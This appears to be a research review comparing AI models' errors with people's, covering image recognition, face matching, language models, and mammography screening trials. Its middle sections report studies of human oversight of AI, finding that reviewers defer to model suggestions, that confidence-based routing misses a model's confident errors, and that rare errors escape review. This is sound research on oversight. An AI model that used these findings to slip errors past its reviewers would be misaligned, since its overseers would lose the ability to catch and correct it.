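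A model could be more accurate than another and still be a worse guide to which silhouettes people found hard. SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, was right on 83.8% of the silhouettes, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 77.5%. Yet the correlation between a model's successes and the share of observers who recognised each silhouette was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Opus. Their different accuracies complicate the comparison, but models with the same accuracy differed too. GPT-5.5 and an older image classifier, ViT-B/16, were both right on 76.2%, with a κ of 0.51 for GPT-5.5 and 0.22 for ViT-B/16. Eighty silhouettes are too few to rank similar models, but the gap in κ between these two is probably real.

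Here, "more accurate than people" means more accurate than people who saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second. People with more time might identify more silhouettes correctly and fail on different ones. A radiologist who can study an image for several minutes is much harder to outperform, and these experiments provide little evidence about how a model would compare.

The difficulty of the images also matters. Xu and colleagues re-analysed the 2021 images, grouping them by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They left out images so distorted that people could only guess, because we can't learn anything about people or models from overlap between guesses. Models that combine vision and language had the most consistently human-like errors, but no model came near the level of agreement between people. This doesn't contradict the results for the four models that reached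 that level on silhouettes, because Xu and colleagues tested older models on many more kinds of distortion.

Models can disagree with people even when the people all agree with each other. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four models built to resist small image changes designed to fool them. When all ten participants put an image in the same one of two categories, the models chose that category only 45% to 55% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

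### Evidence from face recognition

Recognising silhouettes is unlike the decisions that organisations hand over to models. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025), Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo studied a more practical task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They averaged the scores of two older systems, both trained on the same collection of photographs, to get one machine answer for each pair, which was right on 93.5% of pairs. They then had 162 online participants judge 543 pairs, made up of all 363 that the machine got wrong and 180 that it got right. Three people judged each pair.

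The participants rarely mistook two different people for the same person. The machine had made 126 of these false matches, and the participants' average answer was wrong on only 4.8% of them, or about six. They did much worse when both photographs showed the same person, wrongly answering "different" on about 30% of those pairs. They tended to make these mistakes on pairs the machine had also got wrong, and they struggled more when both systems had missed the match than when only one had.

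People and the machine therefore share many of their missed matches but very few of their false ones, and a single κ for all pairs would hide this difference. The difference matters to the police because a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as happened to Robert Williams in the United States in 2020.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also measured how well the participants agreed with one another, using a version of kappa for several raters that compares answers instead of errors. Kappa was 0.51 on pairs that the machine got right and −0.05, no better than chance, on pairs that it got wrong. This suggests that people also find the pairs that the machine gets wrong confusing. But the participants reliably rejected the false matches, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement. The study also gives −0.05 for the pairs that the participants themselves misjudged, so it isn't clear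 which set the figure describes.

The study oversampled machine errors, which make up two-thirds of its 543 pairs but only about one in fifteen pairs in the original test. Because it includes every machine error, it gives a fairly good estimate of how often people are right when the machine is wrong. It gives a much weaker estimate of how often people are wrong when the machine is right, because each of the 180 sampled successes represents about 28 pairs in the original test.

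Suppose the participants had misjudged nine of those 180 pairs, or 5%. That rate would mean about 250 errors among the roughly 5,000 pairs that the machine got right, but with sampling error alone the number could be anywhere from about 120 to 470. The lower figure is about a third of the number of machine errors and the upper figure is well above it, so the same sample could fit people who are more or less accurate than the machine. The participants were also ordinary internet users, and earlier research suggests that trained face examiners do better on difficult pairs.

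### Evidence from language models

The results of comparing language models with people vary widely by task. In one of the larger samples, Shi and colleagues' questions about overseeing AI systems, the committees of raters and Sonnet were both right or both wrong on 71.8% of them, compared with 53.8% expected by chance, so κ was about 0.39. For Google's Gemini, κ was about 0.41. Only the people were right on a relatively large share of the questions about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims, while only the model was right on a large share of those about bias and fairness.

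In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, language models and experts showed almost no overlap in their errors on research pitches beyond what chance would produce. The models and the experts' majority vote were both right on 24 of the 89 pitches and both wrong on 20. This is 49.4% agreement, against 47.8% expected by chance, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.03. The experts were right on only 42% of the pitches, so many of their errors may have been random, and a model could not share a pattern in those. With so few pitches, κ could also easily be off by 0.2.

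*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four models at spotting synthetic images that could serve as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and each model's ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, much weaker than the correlations among the models.

Forecasts can be wrong by different amounts, so researchers compare the sizes and directions of the errors. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors were strongly correlated on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, and more weakly correlated on a set of social science studies. They then tried to make the models err differently with strategies such as asking them to argue against people's reasoning or to use other information. The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of strategy and task. Prompting alone probably won't give an organisation a model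 that makes up for people's weaknesses.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pooled results on the automatic grading of short answers, found that giving a model the answers that human graders find easy and keeping the difficult ones for people could fail. Language models struggled with some questions that people graded consistently, particularly when the models had to work out the meaning of a badly written answer. Questions on which human graders disagreed weren't necessarily hard for models. Human graders may disagree because the question or the marking guide is unclear, while a model may fail because it is unused to children's spelling.

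Most of these comparisons don't measure how much people's errors overlap with each other. Without that measurement, a low overlap between a model's errors and people's might mean that the model works differently from people, or that people's own errors vary so much that nobody could match them.

### Does greater accuracy bring more human-like errors?

For distorted images, whether more accurate models make more human-like errors depends on whether models have overtaken people. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were still more accurate than the models on five of the 17 sets of images: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On those sets, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, where models had overtaken people, the more accurate models didn't make more human-like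 errors.

The limit on κ could explain part of this pattern. If a person is right on 75% of images, the highest possible κ is 0.56 for a model that is right on 54%, 1 for a model that is right on 75%, and 0.27 for a model that is right on 95%. The maximum therefore rises as the model's accuracy approaches the person's, and falls as the model becomes more accurate than the person.

In 2020, the networks were right on 54% of silhouettes on average and people on 75%, and the more accurate networks made more human-like errors. By 2026, most of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested were more accurate on silhouettes than the human observers, and accuracy was only loosely related to κ, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Newer models didn't reliably make more human-like errors either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their κ values were 0.33 and 0.39,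 compared with 0.59 for Opus 4.6.

On ordinary photographs, the 2020 study found that more accurate networks made errors that were less like people's. This result is weak because it rests on two observers and on accuracies around 96%, where κ is unstable. The face recognition study can't show a trend because it covered only two systems, both highly accurate on standard tests.

For language models, researchers have mostly compared models of different sizes, and size is only a rough guide to accuracy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from a few given letters, with data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The correlation between what people found hard and what a model missed was 0.28 to 0.30 for four sizes of the open model Qwen. It was 0.41 to 0.42 for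 Claude Haiku and GPT-5 mini, which were also better at the puzzles. Models' mistakes matched human difficulty more closely in the families that performed better, but no more closely in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined multiple-choice tests and found a moderate correlation between the wrong options that models rated as likely and those that students chose. Small models made more mistakes than large ones but matched students about as well. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how difficult questions would be for students. Larger models tended to converge on similar estimates, which differed from the difficulty students actually experienced.

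So greater accuracy doesn't generally make a model's errors more like people's. The clearest exception is distorted images on which models are still less accurate than people. But greater accuracy does limit how much people could add, because Ω can't exceed the model's error rate.

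## Can human reviewers correct the mistakes that only the model makes?

Ω counts the model's mistakes that a person judging the same cases separately would have avoided. But supervisors usually see the model's answer before settling on their own, and they may give up a judgement that was right.

To study this problem, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on a set of questions about overseeing AI systems. Always choosing the better answer between Sonnet's and that of an unaided committee of raters would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to achieve some of that gain by showing raters a model's work before they answered, and by writing rules to choose between human and model answers afterwards.

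### Answering with the model's help

In one kind of help, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each, and the rater picked one. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that raters wouldn't simply take its top answer. In the other kind, Gemini broke each question into smaller ones, filled in those on which repeated attempts gave the same answer, and left the rest to the rater. It then divided any unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to check.

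| | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Committee accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

With Sonnet's help, the raters' overall accuracy fell by less than a point, but they were right much less often where the model was wrong. By these figures, Sonnet's help cut Ω from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowers the perfect router's score from 78.0% to about 72.4%. An organisation that looked only at the raters' overall accuracy would have missed this loss.

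Gemini's help brought a small benefit. Committees that used it scored about two percentage points higher than unaided committees and one point higher than Gemini alone, which answered 63.4% of the questions correctly. A perfect router could have added 13 points to Gemini's score.

Raters often failed to recognise a right answer. When Sonnet's first choice on a question about lies was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't following its ranking. They may have shared its misconception or found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing. Gemini's method had a different weakness. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work and added little of their own.

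Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences other than the help may explain part of the change. They also tested each method with only one model. On two sets of factual questions, the models that answered alone could search for information, but those that helped raters could not. This may have contributed to a 26.3-point fall on one of those sets when raters had Sonnet's suggestions. Still, both methods raised accuracy where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong, as we'd expect if people adopted the model's answers.

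### Choosing between separate answers

If seeing the model's answer spoils people's judgement, an organisation could collect the person's and the model's answers separately and choose between them later. Shi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing. The first took the answer with the higher confidence score, after adjusting the scores to match past accuracy. The second used the person's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both scores to predict whether each answer was right.

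They tested these rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment method and human-model pairing. For each combination they reported whichever rule did best on the test questions, which overstates how well the rules work. Even so, the routed answers averaged 0.3 points below those of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Routing improved accuracy in some combinations, but usually by far less than a perfect router would have.

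The rules failed largely because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini is 68%, and guessing would give 50%. Adjusting the scores so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time doesn't solve this, because it can leave right and wrong answers ranked in much the same order. A router that relies on the model's confidence also won't send the model's confident errors to the people who might have caught them.

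Routing doesn't undo the effect of seeing the model's answer either. On questions that the model got wrong, the routed answers were 7.2 points less accurate when raters had Sonnet's suggestions than when they had worked unaided. With Gemini's method, they were 1.7 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who had used Gemini's help were also more confident, so the router chose their answers more often.

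Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or having them answer before they see the verdict. They recommend testing such methods on the model's confident errors, because routing by confidence is likely to miss them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people who weigh a model's advice carefully can misuse it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses correlation neglect, the habit of treating advice as independent of what one already knows when both rest partly on the same evidence.

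In its example, one person in 1,000 has a rare disease. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one flag is available, a patient with that flag has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor and the model rely on separate evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the model instead reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83.1%.

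The framework's general model has a person and an AI system estimate an unknown quantity from a shared pool of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let *c* be the amount of information that is available before anyone looks at the clues, *h* the amount in the person's clues and *m* the amount in the AI's. Information here means precision, the inverse of variance. The expected squared errors are:

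- Person alone: 1 ÷ (*c* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (*c* + *m*)
- Person who sees the AI's advice and neglects the overlap: 1 ÷ (*c* + *h* + *m*) + 2λ*m* ÷ (*c* + *h* + *m*)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. When λ is below one half, the advice always improves on the person's own judgement. When λ is above one half, advice from a weak AI system makes the person worse, and it helps only once *m* exceeds (*c* + *h*)(2λ − 1). If the AI becomes strong enough, its answer alone beats the answer of a person who double-counts the evidence. With *c* and *h* both set to 1, so that *m* = 1 means the AI has as much information as the person, the formulas give these ranges:

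| Overlap (λ) | Person alone does best | Person with advice does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | *m* below 1.55 | *m* above 1.55 |
| 67% | *m* below 0.68 | *m* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *m* above 1.10 |
| 85% | *m* below 1 | Never | *m* above 1 |

A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with advice than without it, or worse than the AI alone. In this model, the only reason to remove the person is therefore that people use the advice badly. Training that reduced double-counting would keep people useful for longer, and so would an AI system built to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

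Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. A stronger system that draws more clues from the same pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly the same proportions as before. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports results consistent with this. The newer version of its mammography program improved on cancers that screening already caught but not on interval cancers. A new kind of scan or sensor could change the overlap by giving the AI different clues.

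The framework is theoretical, and measuring λ in real tasks is left to later work. The framework also assumes people know how reliable they and the AI are, which is probably untrue of online raters. Shi and colleagues' results therefore don't confirm it. Their raters may have double-counted shared evidence or simply deferred to the model.

### Looking for errors that rarely happen

When a model makes fewer errors, each one can be harder for its supervisor to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites earlier research showing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. It also recounts Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people to monitor a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways, and that people do both badly.

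Naito calculates the number of errors that get past review by multiplying the number of outputs, the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers miss. If a model produces 100,000 outputs with an error rate of 1%, and reviewers catch half of the errors, 500 get through. If a better model halves the error rate but reviewers now catch only 20%, 400 get through, which is only a fifth fewer. If the organisation also uses the better model for 25% more work, the number returns to 500. These detection rates are invented, and Naito offers no new measurements, so an organisation would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers' attention declines, which it could do by planting known errors among the outputs.

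Trained people can correct a model's errors very well when those errors are common. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, examined 3,409 head scans from Moscow hospitals, 1,101 of which showed bleeding in the skull. Three commercial AI services missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms. Radiologists who could consult the services' output reported all 45 and raised 4 false alarms, but missed 12 bleeds that the AI had flagged.

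The AI was wrong on about 10% of these scans, so the radiologists had good reason to keep checking. Unlike Shi and colleagues' raters, they were also specialists who could see the full scan. However, the result probably overstates the accuracy of both the radiologists and the AI. The experts who decided which scans showed bleeding could see the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, which could have made them less likely to notice a bleed that both had missed. They recorded no such bleed. Using the AI was also optional, so some radiologists may have ignored it.

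### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

Breast screening is a harder test of attention because radiologists are looking for something rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that they interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Breast screening also has the best trials of models working alongside people.

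In the MASAI trial in Sweden, half of the women had standard reading by two radiologists and half had reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain exactly what the AI did:

1. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. It sent examinations with scores of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 to two.
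3. It marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists looked at the images without these marks first and then with them.
4. It showed radiologists the risk score for every examination. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist read every examination, so the AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Where two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first one's assessment, as in the standard group.

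*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a substitute is worse than the original by no more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed the test but wasn't shown to be superior. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

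This is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI. Most of the women who had a single reader were healthy. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, which in MASAI would have sent them to two radiologists. The procedure is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads the scan, knowing that the software rated cancer as unlikely. If radiologists had missed many more of these cancers than usual, the interval cancer rate should have risen, but it didn't.

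The trial therefore supports using a model to decide how much human attention an examination gets, but not removing people altogether. Gommers likewise pointed out, in remarks published by the medical news outlet AJMC, that at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

### The model as a separate reader

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested the AI as a reader in its own right. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's conclusions. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's scores and marks in view, and decided whether to recall the woman. This let the researchers work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found:

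| Who did the first reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged, and both radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged, so their total detections were almost the same. According to Karolinska Institutet (2023), the research university behind the trial, the AI alone produced 55% fewer false positives than two radiologists.

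"The AI alone" describes only the first reading, because two radiologists still decided whom to recall. The trial counted only cancers that doctors diagnosed within three months of the mammogram. Tumours that all three readers missed don't appear in these figures, so the figures can't be used to calculate sensitivity. The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that, on older images, one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The 4% increase in new patients is encouraging, though this choice of threshold partly explains it.

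A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI reader to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. Together, the three found 115 cancers. The radiologists found 105 and the AI found 102, with 92 in common, so 13 were found only by the radiologists and 10 only by the AI. The study also estimates how many cancers would be found if the AI replaced one radiologist, giving 111 in one table column and 110 in others. The estimate is an average over ten radiologists, so rounding may explain the difference. Both figures are higher than the 105 that two radiologists found, but with so few cancers the gain could be due to chance.

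Larger studies have had similar results. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that a Dutch-led team found more cancers with one radiologist and AI than with standard double reading, regardless of breast density.

### Which cancers does each side miss?

Replacing a human reader with AI changes which women have a missed cancer, even if fewer cancers are missed overall. van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues looked at 26 cancers on which an AI system and at least one radiologist disagreed, in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025). The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that people missed. Fourteen other radiologists reviewed the images and rated the cancers that people missed as clearly visible more often than those the AI missed. This suggests that people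 sometimes overlook large tumours through lapses of attention, while the AI misses small ones that are hard to see.

That pattern may not hold for other software or other women. In the German study, the AI found 36 of 39 invasive tumours up to 10 mm, and the average radiologist found 28. Van Winkel and colleagues also chose their cases from older research collections with an unusually high share of cancers. They counted a cancer as missed by people if a single radiologist had missed it. Their result, based on 26 cases, justifies investigating tumour size further, but screening services should not plan around it.

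A missed tumour's type matters as well as its size. Of the ten cancers that only the AI found in the German study, nine were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. Of the 13 it missed, four were triple-negative, a more aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs target. Finding a slow-growing tumour can lead to overdiagnosis and treatment of a cancer that would never have caused harm. An aggressive tumour missed until the next screening round can be fatal. So finding ten extra cancers might not make up for missing a few aggressive ones.

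The evidence for this worry is thin, though. The study included only 12 triple-negative cancers, of which the AI found eight and the average radiologist ten, a gap that could easily be due to chance. MASAI's results point the other way, since the women who had AI support had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers MASAI found were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it interprets as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Only longer follow-up, including data on deaths, could settle whether that interpretation is right.

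### How radiologists treat the model's opinion

A second opinion is useful only if the people who make the final decision give it the right weight. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later compared what the panel did with examinations flagged by different readers. The last column here follows from their counts:

| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
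|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, yet it found twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI. The contrast was sharper when two readers agreed. When the AI and one radiologist flagged an examination, the panel was less likely to recall the woman than when two radiologists flagged it and the AI didn't, but about seven times as likely to find cancer.

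This looks like correlation neglect in practice. Two radiologists have similar training and may be misled by the same harmless shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a radiologist and a model. The panel seems to have treated it as stronger. Another possible reason is that the absence of a flag from the model was itself good evidence that the woman was healthy.

The panel could find cancer only in women it recalled, so these figures can't show how many women with cancer it failed to recall. It dismissed 1,800 examinations that only the AI had flagged. If some of those women had cancer, the panel overruled the AI when it was right.

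Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a different arrangement, in which the second reader sees the first reader's marks. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers chose at random whether the first opinion came from an AI system or another radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. Across 1,760 readings, counting each breast separately, the second readers corrected 213 of the 446 wrong first opinions and wrongly changed 68 of the 1,314 right ones.

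The odds that the second readers overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. They also made more corrections when they knew whose opinion it was. They may have been more willing to overrule the AI, or its mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. They rejected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over harmless lumps.

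This scrutiny didn't make up for a weaker first reader. The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI alone was right only 74.0% of the time, mostly because it raised many false alarms. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the final figures as the AI's own.) The second readers also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks, which helps explain why the final sensitivity was 85.2% after the AI and 90.7% after a radiologist.

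The radiologists who gave the first opinions were right 84.5% of the time on their own. Those who reviewed this AI's marks did somewhat worse, although they were different radiologists. With a more accurate AI, reviewers might well do better than radiologists working alone.

### The extra work of settling disagreements

Readers who make different mistakes disagree more often, and someone has to settle each disagreement. In a simulation with 275,900 cases, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that replacing the second radiologist with AI would raise the share of cases needing a further decision from 3.3% to 12.3%. Total human workload would still fall by 30% to 45%, because the AI would take over many routine readings.

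The saving disappears if the AI is an addition instead of a replacement. In the German study, adding the AI as a third reader found ten more cancers, but it raised the number of cases before the panel from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalled women from 689 to 838.

Most of this work involves false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, reported on a study in which AI and radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, with an overlap of 13%. A service that follows up every flag from either reader will therefore face almost twice as many false alarms as with one reader. The false alarms raised by both are more worth following up, because they more often involved high-risk growths.

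The extra work also depends on the AI's threshold, and the right setting can differ between clinics. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the threshold needed resetting because the new images differed from the old ones. A panel that gets too many weak flags may start to dismiss good ones too.

### Why separate readings can help

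A radiologist who reads separately, without seeing the AI's answer, can't be swayed by it, so all of Ω remains available. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Ω fell by almost half when raters saw Sonnet's suggestions. Separate readings also reveal disagreements, where at least one reading must be wrong, and the panel can concentrate on those cases.

Screening has a further advantage over the questions that Shi and colleagues used. The panel can recall the woman for more images and, if necessary, a biopsy, so it doesn't have to guess which reader to believe. A false alarm is much less harmful than a missed cancer, so it makes sense to investigate when either reader is worried. Many other decisions lack such a follow-up test. Two people who disagree about whether an AI system's plan is safe may have no quick way to find out, and a hiring panel never learns how a rejected applicant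 would have done.

The trials don't establish that separate reading is better, even in screening. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, and the results were at least as impressive as those of ScreenTrustCAD. But the two trials can't be compared directly because they used different software, thresholds and measures of success. MASAI's radiologists also looked at the images before the AI's marks appeared, which may have protected some of their independence. A fairer test would use one AI system and randomly assign radiologists to see its answer before or after they record their own.

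## Should worse performance on some groups stop a model from replacing people?

A good overall result can hide a loss for some patients. A screening service might find more cancers overall with a model than without one, yet miss more in older women or Black women. Whether that should rule the model out depends largely on how well people did for the same patients, but the service first has to discover the gap.

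### How researchers look for gaps

Disaggregated evaluations are simple to calculate, but *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows how much their results depend on choices made beforehand.

The choice of groups matters because a model can do worse on people who share two traits than on people with either trait. Gender Shades, a study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Existing collections of photographs were of little use for finding this because they included few darker-skinned women (7.4% of one collection and 4.4% of another), so the researchers built their own from pictures of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

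Test conditions can create or hide a performance gap between groups. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light won't show the difference. The US standards agency NIST found that face recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that the time between the photographs differed among the groups and might explain the result. A test can also leave out the people a system serves worst, for example by using only images in which software has already detected a face.

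Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps between groups, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance and account for other factors that affect performance. They consider most of the well-known evaluations exploratory. A gap found in an exploratory evaluation is a good reason to run a stricter test, but a weaker reason to reject a model.

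Stricter tests need many people with the condition in each group. If a model finds 48 of 60 cancers in a group, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Researchers need about 900 positive cases in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a true sensitivity of 80% from one of 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. If 1% of people have the condition, researchers have to test about 90,000 people per group. The MASAI trial screened 105,915 women and found fewer than 900 cancers in total.

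Groups shrink quickly when several traits define them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from American hospital records. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 were over 80, and six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and race had fewer than 25 patients.

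Their method estimates the results for all the groups together. It treats each group's result as the sum of a baseline, adjustments for sex, age, race and some clinical facts, and a further adjustment for that exact combination. A penalty keeps every adjustment close to zero unless the data support a larger one, so the estimate for a tiny group draws on data from related groups, such as other women of the same age. Herlihy and colleagues checked the method on repeated samples from a larger set of records. For small groups, its estimates were much more accurate than estimates calculated separately for each group, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower. However, a failure peculiar to Hispanic women over 80 will look milder than it is, because the method moves their estimate towards those of patients who don't share the problem.

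Even with this method, they detected no difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients the model missed. They attribute this to a lack of data and don't take it as evidence that the model served every group equally. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about audits in general. An audit may report no gap because there is none, because it examined the wrong features, or because a group was too small, and the reported result looks the same in all three cases. An organisation should therefore ask for the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

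### Groups that nobody named

These methods work only if someone names the groups first, and developers often have little information for doing so. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with any information on race or ethnicity.

Their algorithm for clustering chest X-rays needs no named groups. It sorted the X-rays into 15 clusters using descriptions of the images from the image-and-text model CLIP and scores from the model that looked for enlarged hearts. The researchers then checked which recorded traits were unusually common in each cluster. The enlarged-heart model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across 17 groups defined by records such as age, race and type of X-ray, but from 10% to 98% across the clusters.

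Some of that wider range comes from the method. The algorithm groups images partly by the model's score, so it can put the images that the model flagged in one cluster and those it cleared in another. In the cluster with 98% sensitivity, specificity was only 2%, so the model had flagged nearly everything in it. This identifies a set of unreliable answers, but it does little to show which kinds of patient are at risk.

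The cluster made up mostly of men with a high body-mass index looks more useful. The model found about a tenth of the enlarged hearts there, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a doctor. But the model found 47% of the enlarged hearts among all patients with an index above 40, the same as for the whole test, and 48% among all men. Neither trait explains the failure by itself, so a hospital that selected patients by sex and weight might send many of the wrong patients to a doctor. It would do better to select images by cluster until it understood the cause.

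In another cluster, many patients had pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that cluster, and the average of its sensitivity and specificity on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so this is an early sign that developers can use hidden groups to fix a model as well as criticise it.

### A chest X-ray model with larger gaps than radiologists

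Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, measured radiologists as well as models, whereas many tests of performance across groups measure only the model. The main model they tested was CheXzero, which learned by matching chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to their written reports, without separate disease labels. To test for pneumonia, the researchers gave it one statement that the patient has pneumonia and another that the patient doesn't, and it scored how well each fitted the image.

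They used five collections of images:

| Collection | Source | Images | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No |
| PadChest | Spain | 160,736 | No |
| VinDr | Vietnam | 5,323 | No |

The main comparison with people used 666 CheXpert images that three radiologists had read, and it covered three findings: a widened central chest, fluid around the lungs, and cloudy areas in the lungs. The model was about as good as the radiologists or better. For each finding, given a random patient with the condition and a random patient without it, the model scored the one with the condition higher 92% to 94% of the time.

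Yang and colleagues then compared underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a condition whom a reader declares free of it. They measured the gap in this rate between women and men, Black and white patients, patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and Black women and white men. The model's gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps for all three findings, especially between Black women and white men. The researchers report the same pattern on the Vietnamese images, and similar disparities in a second model.

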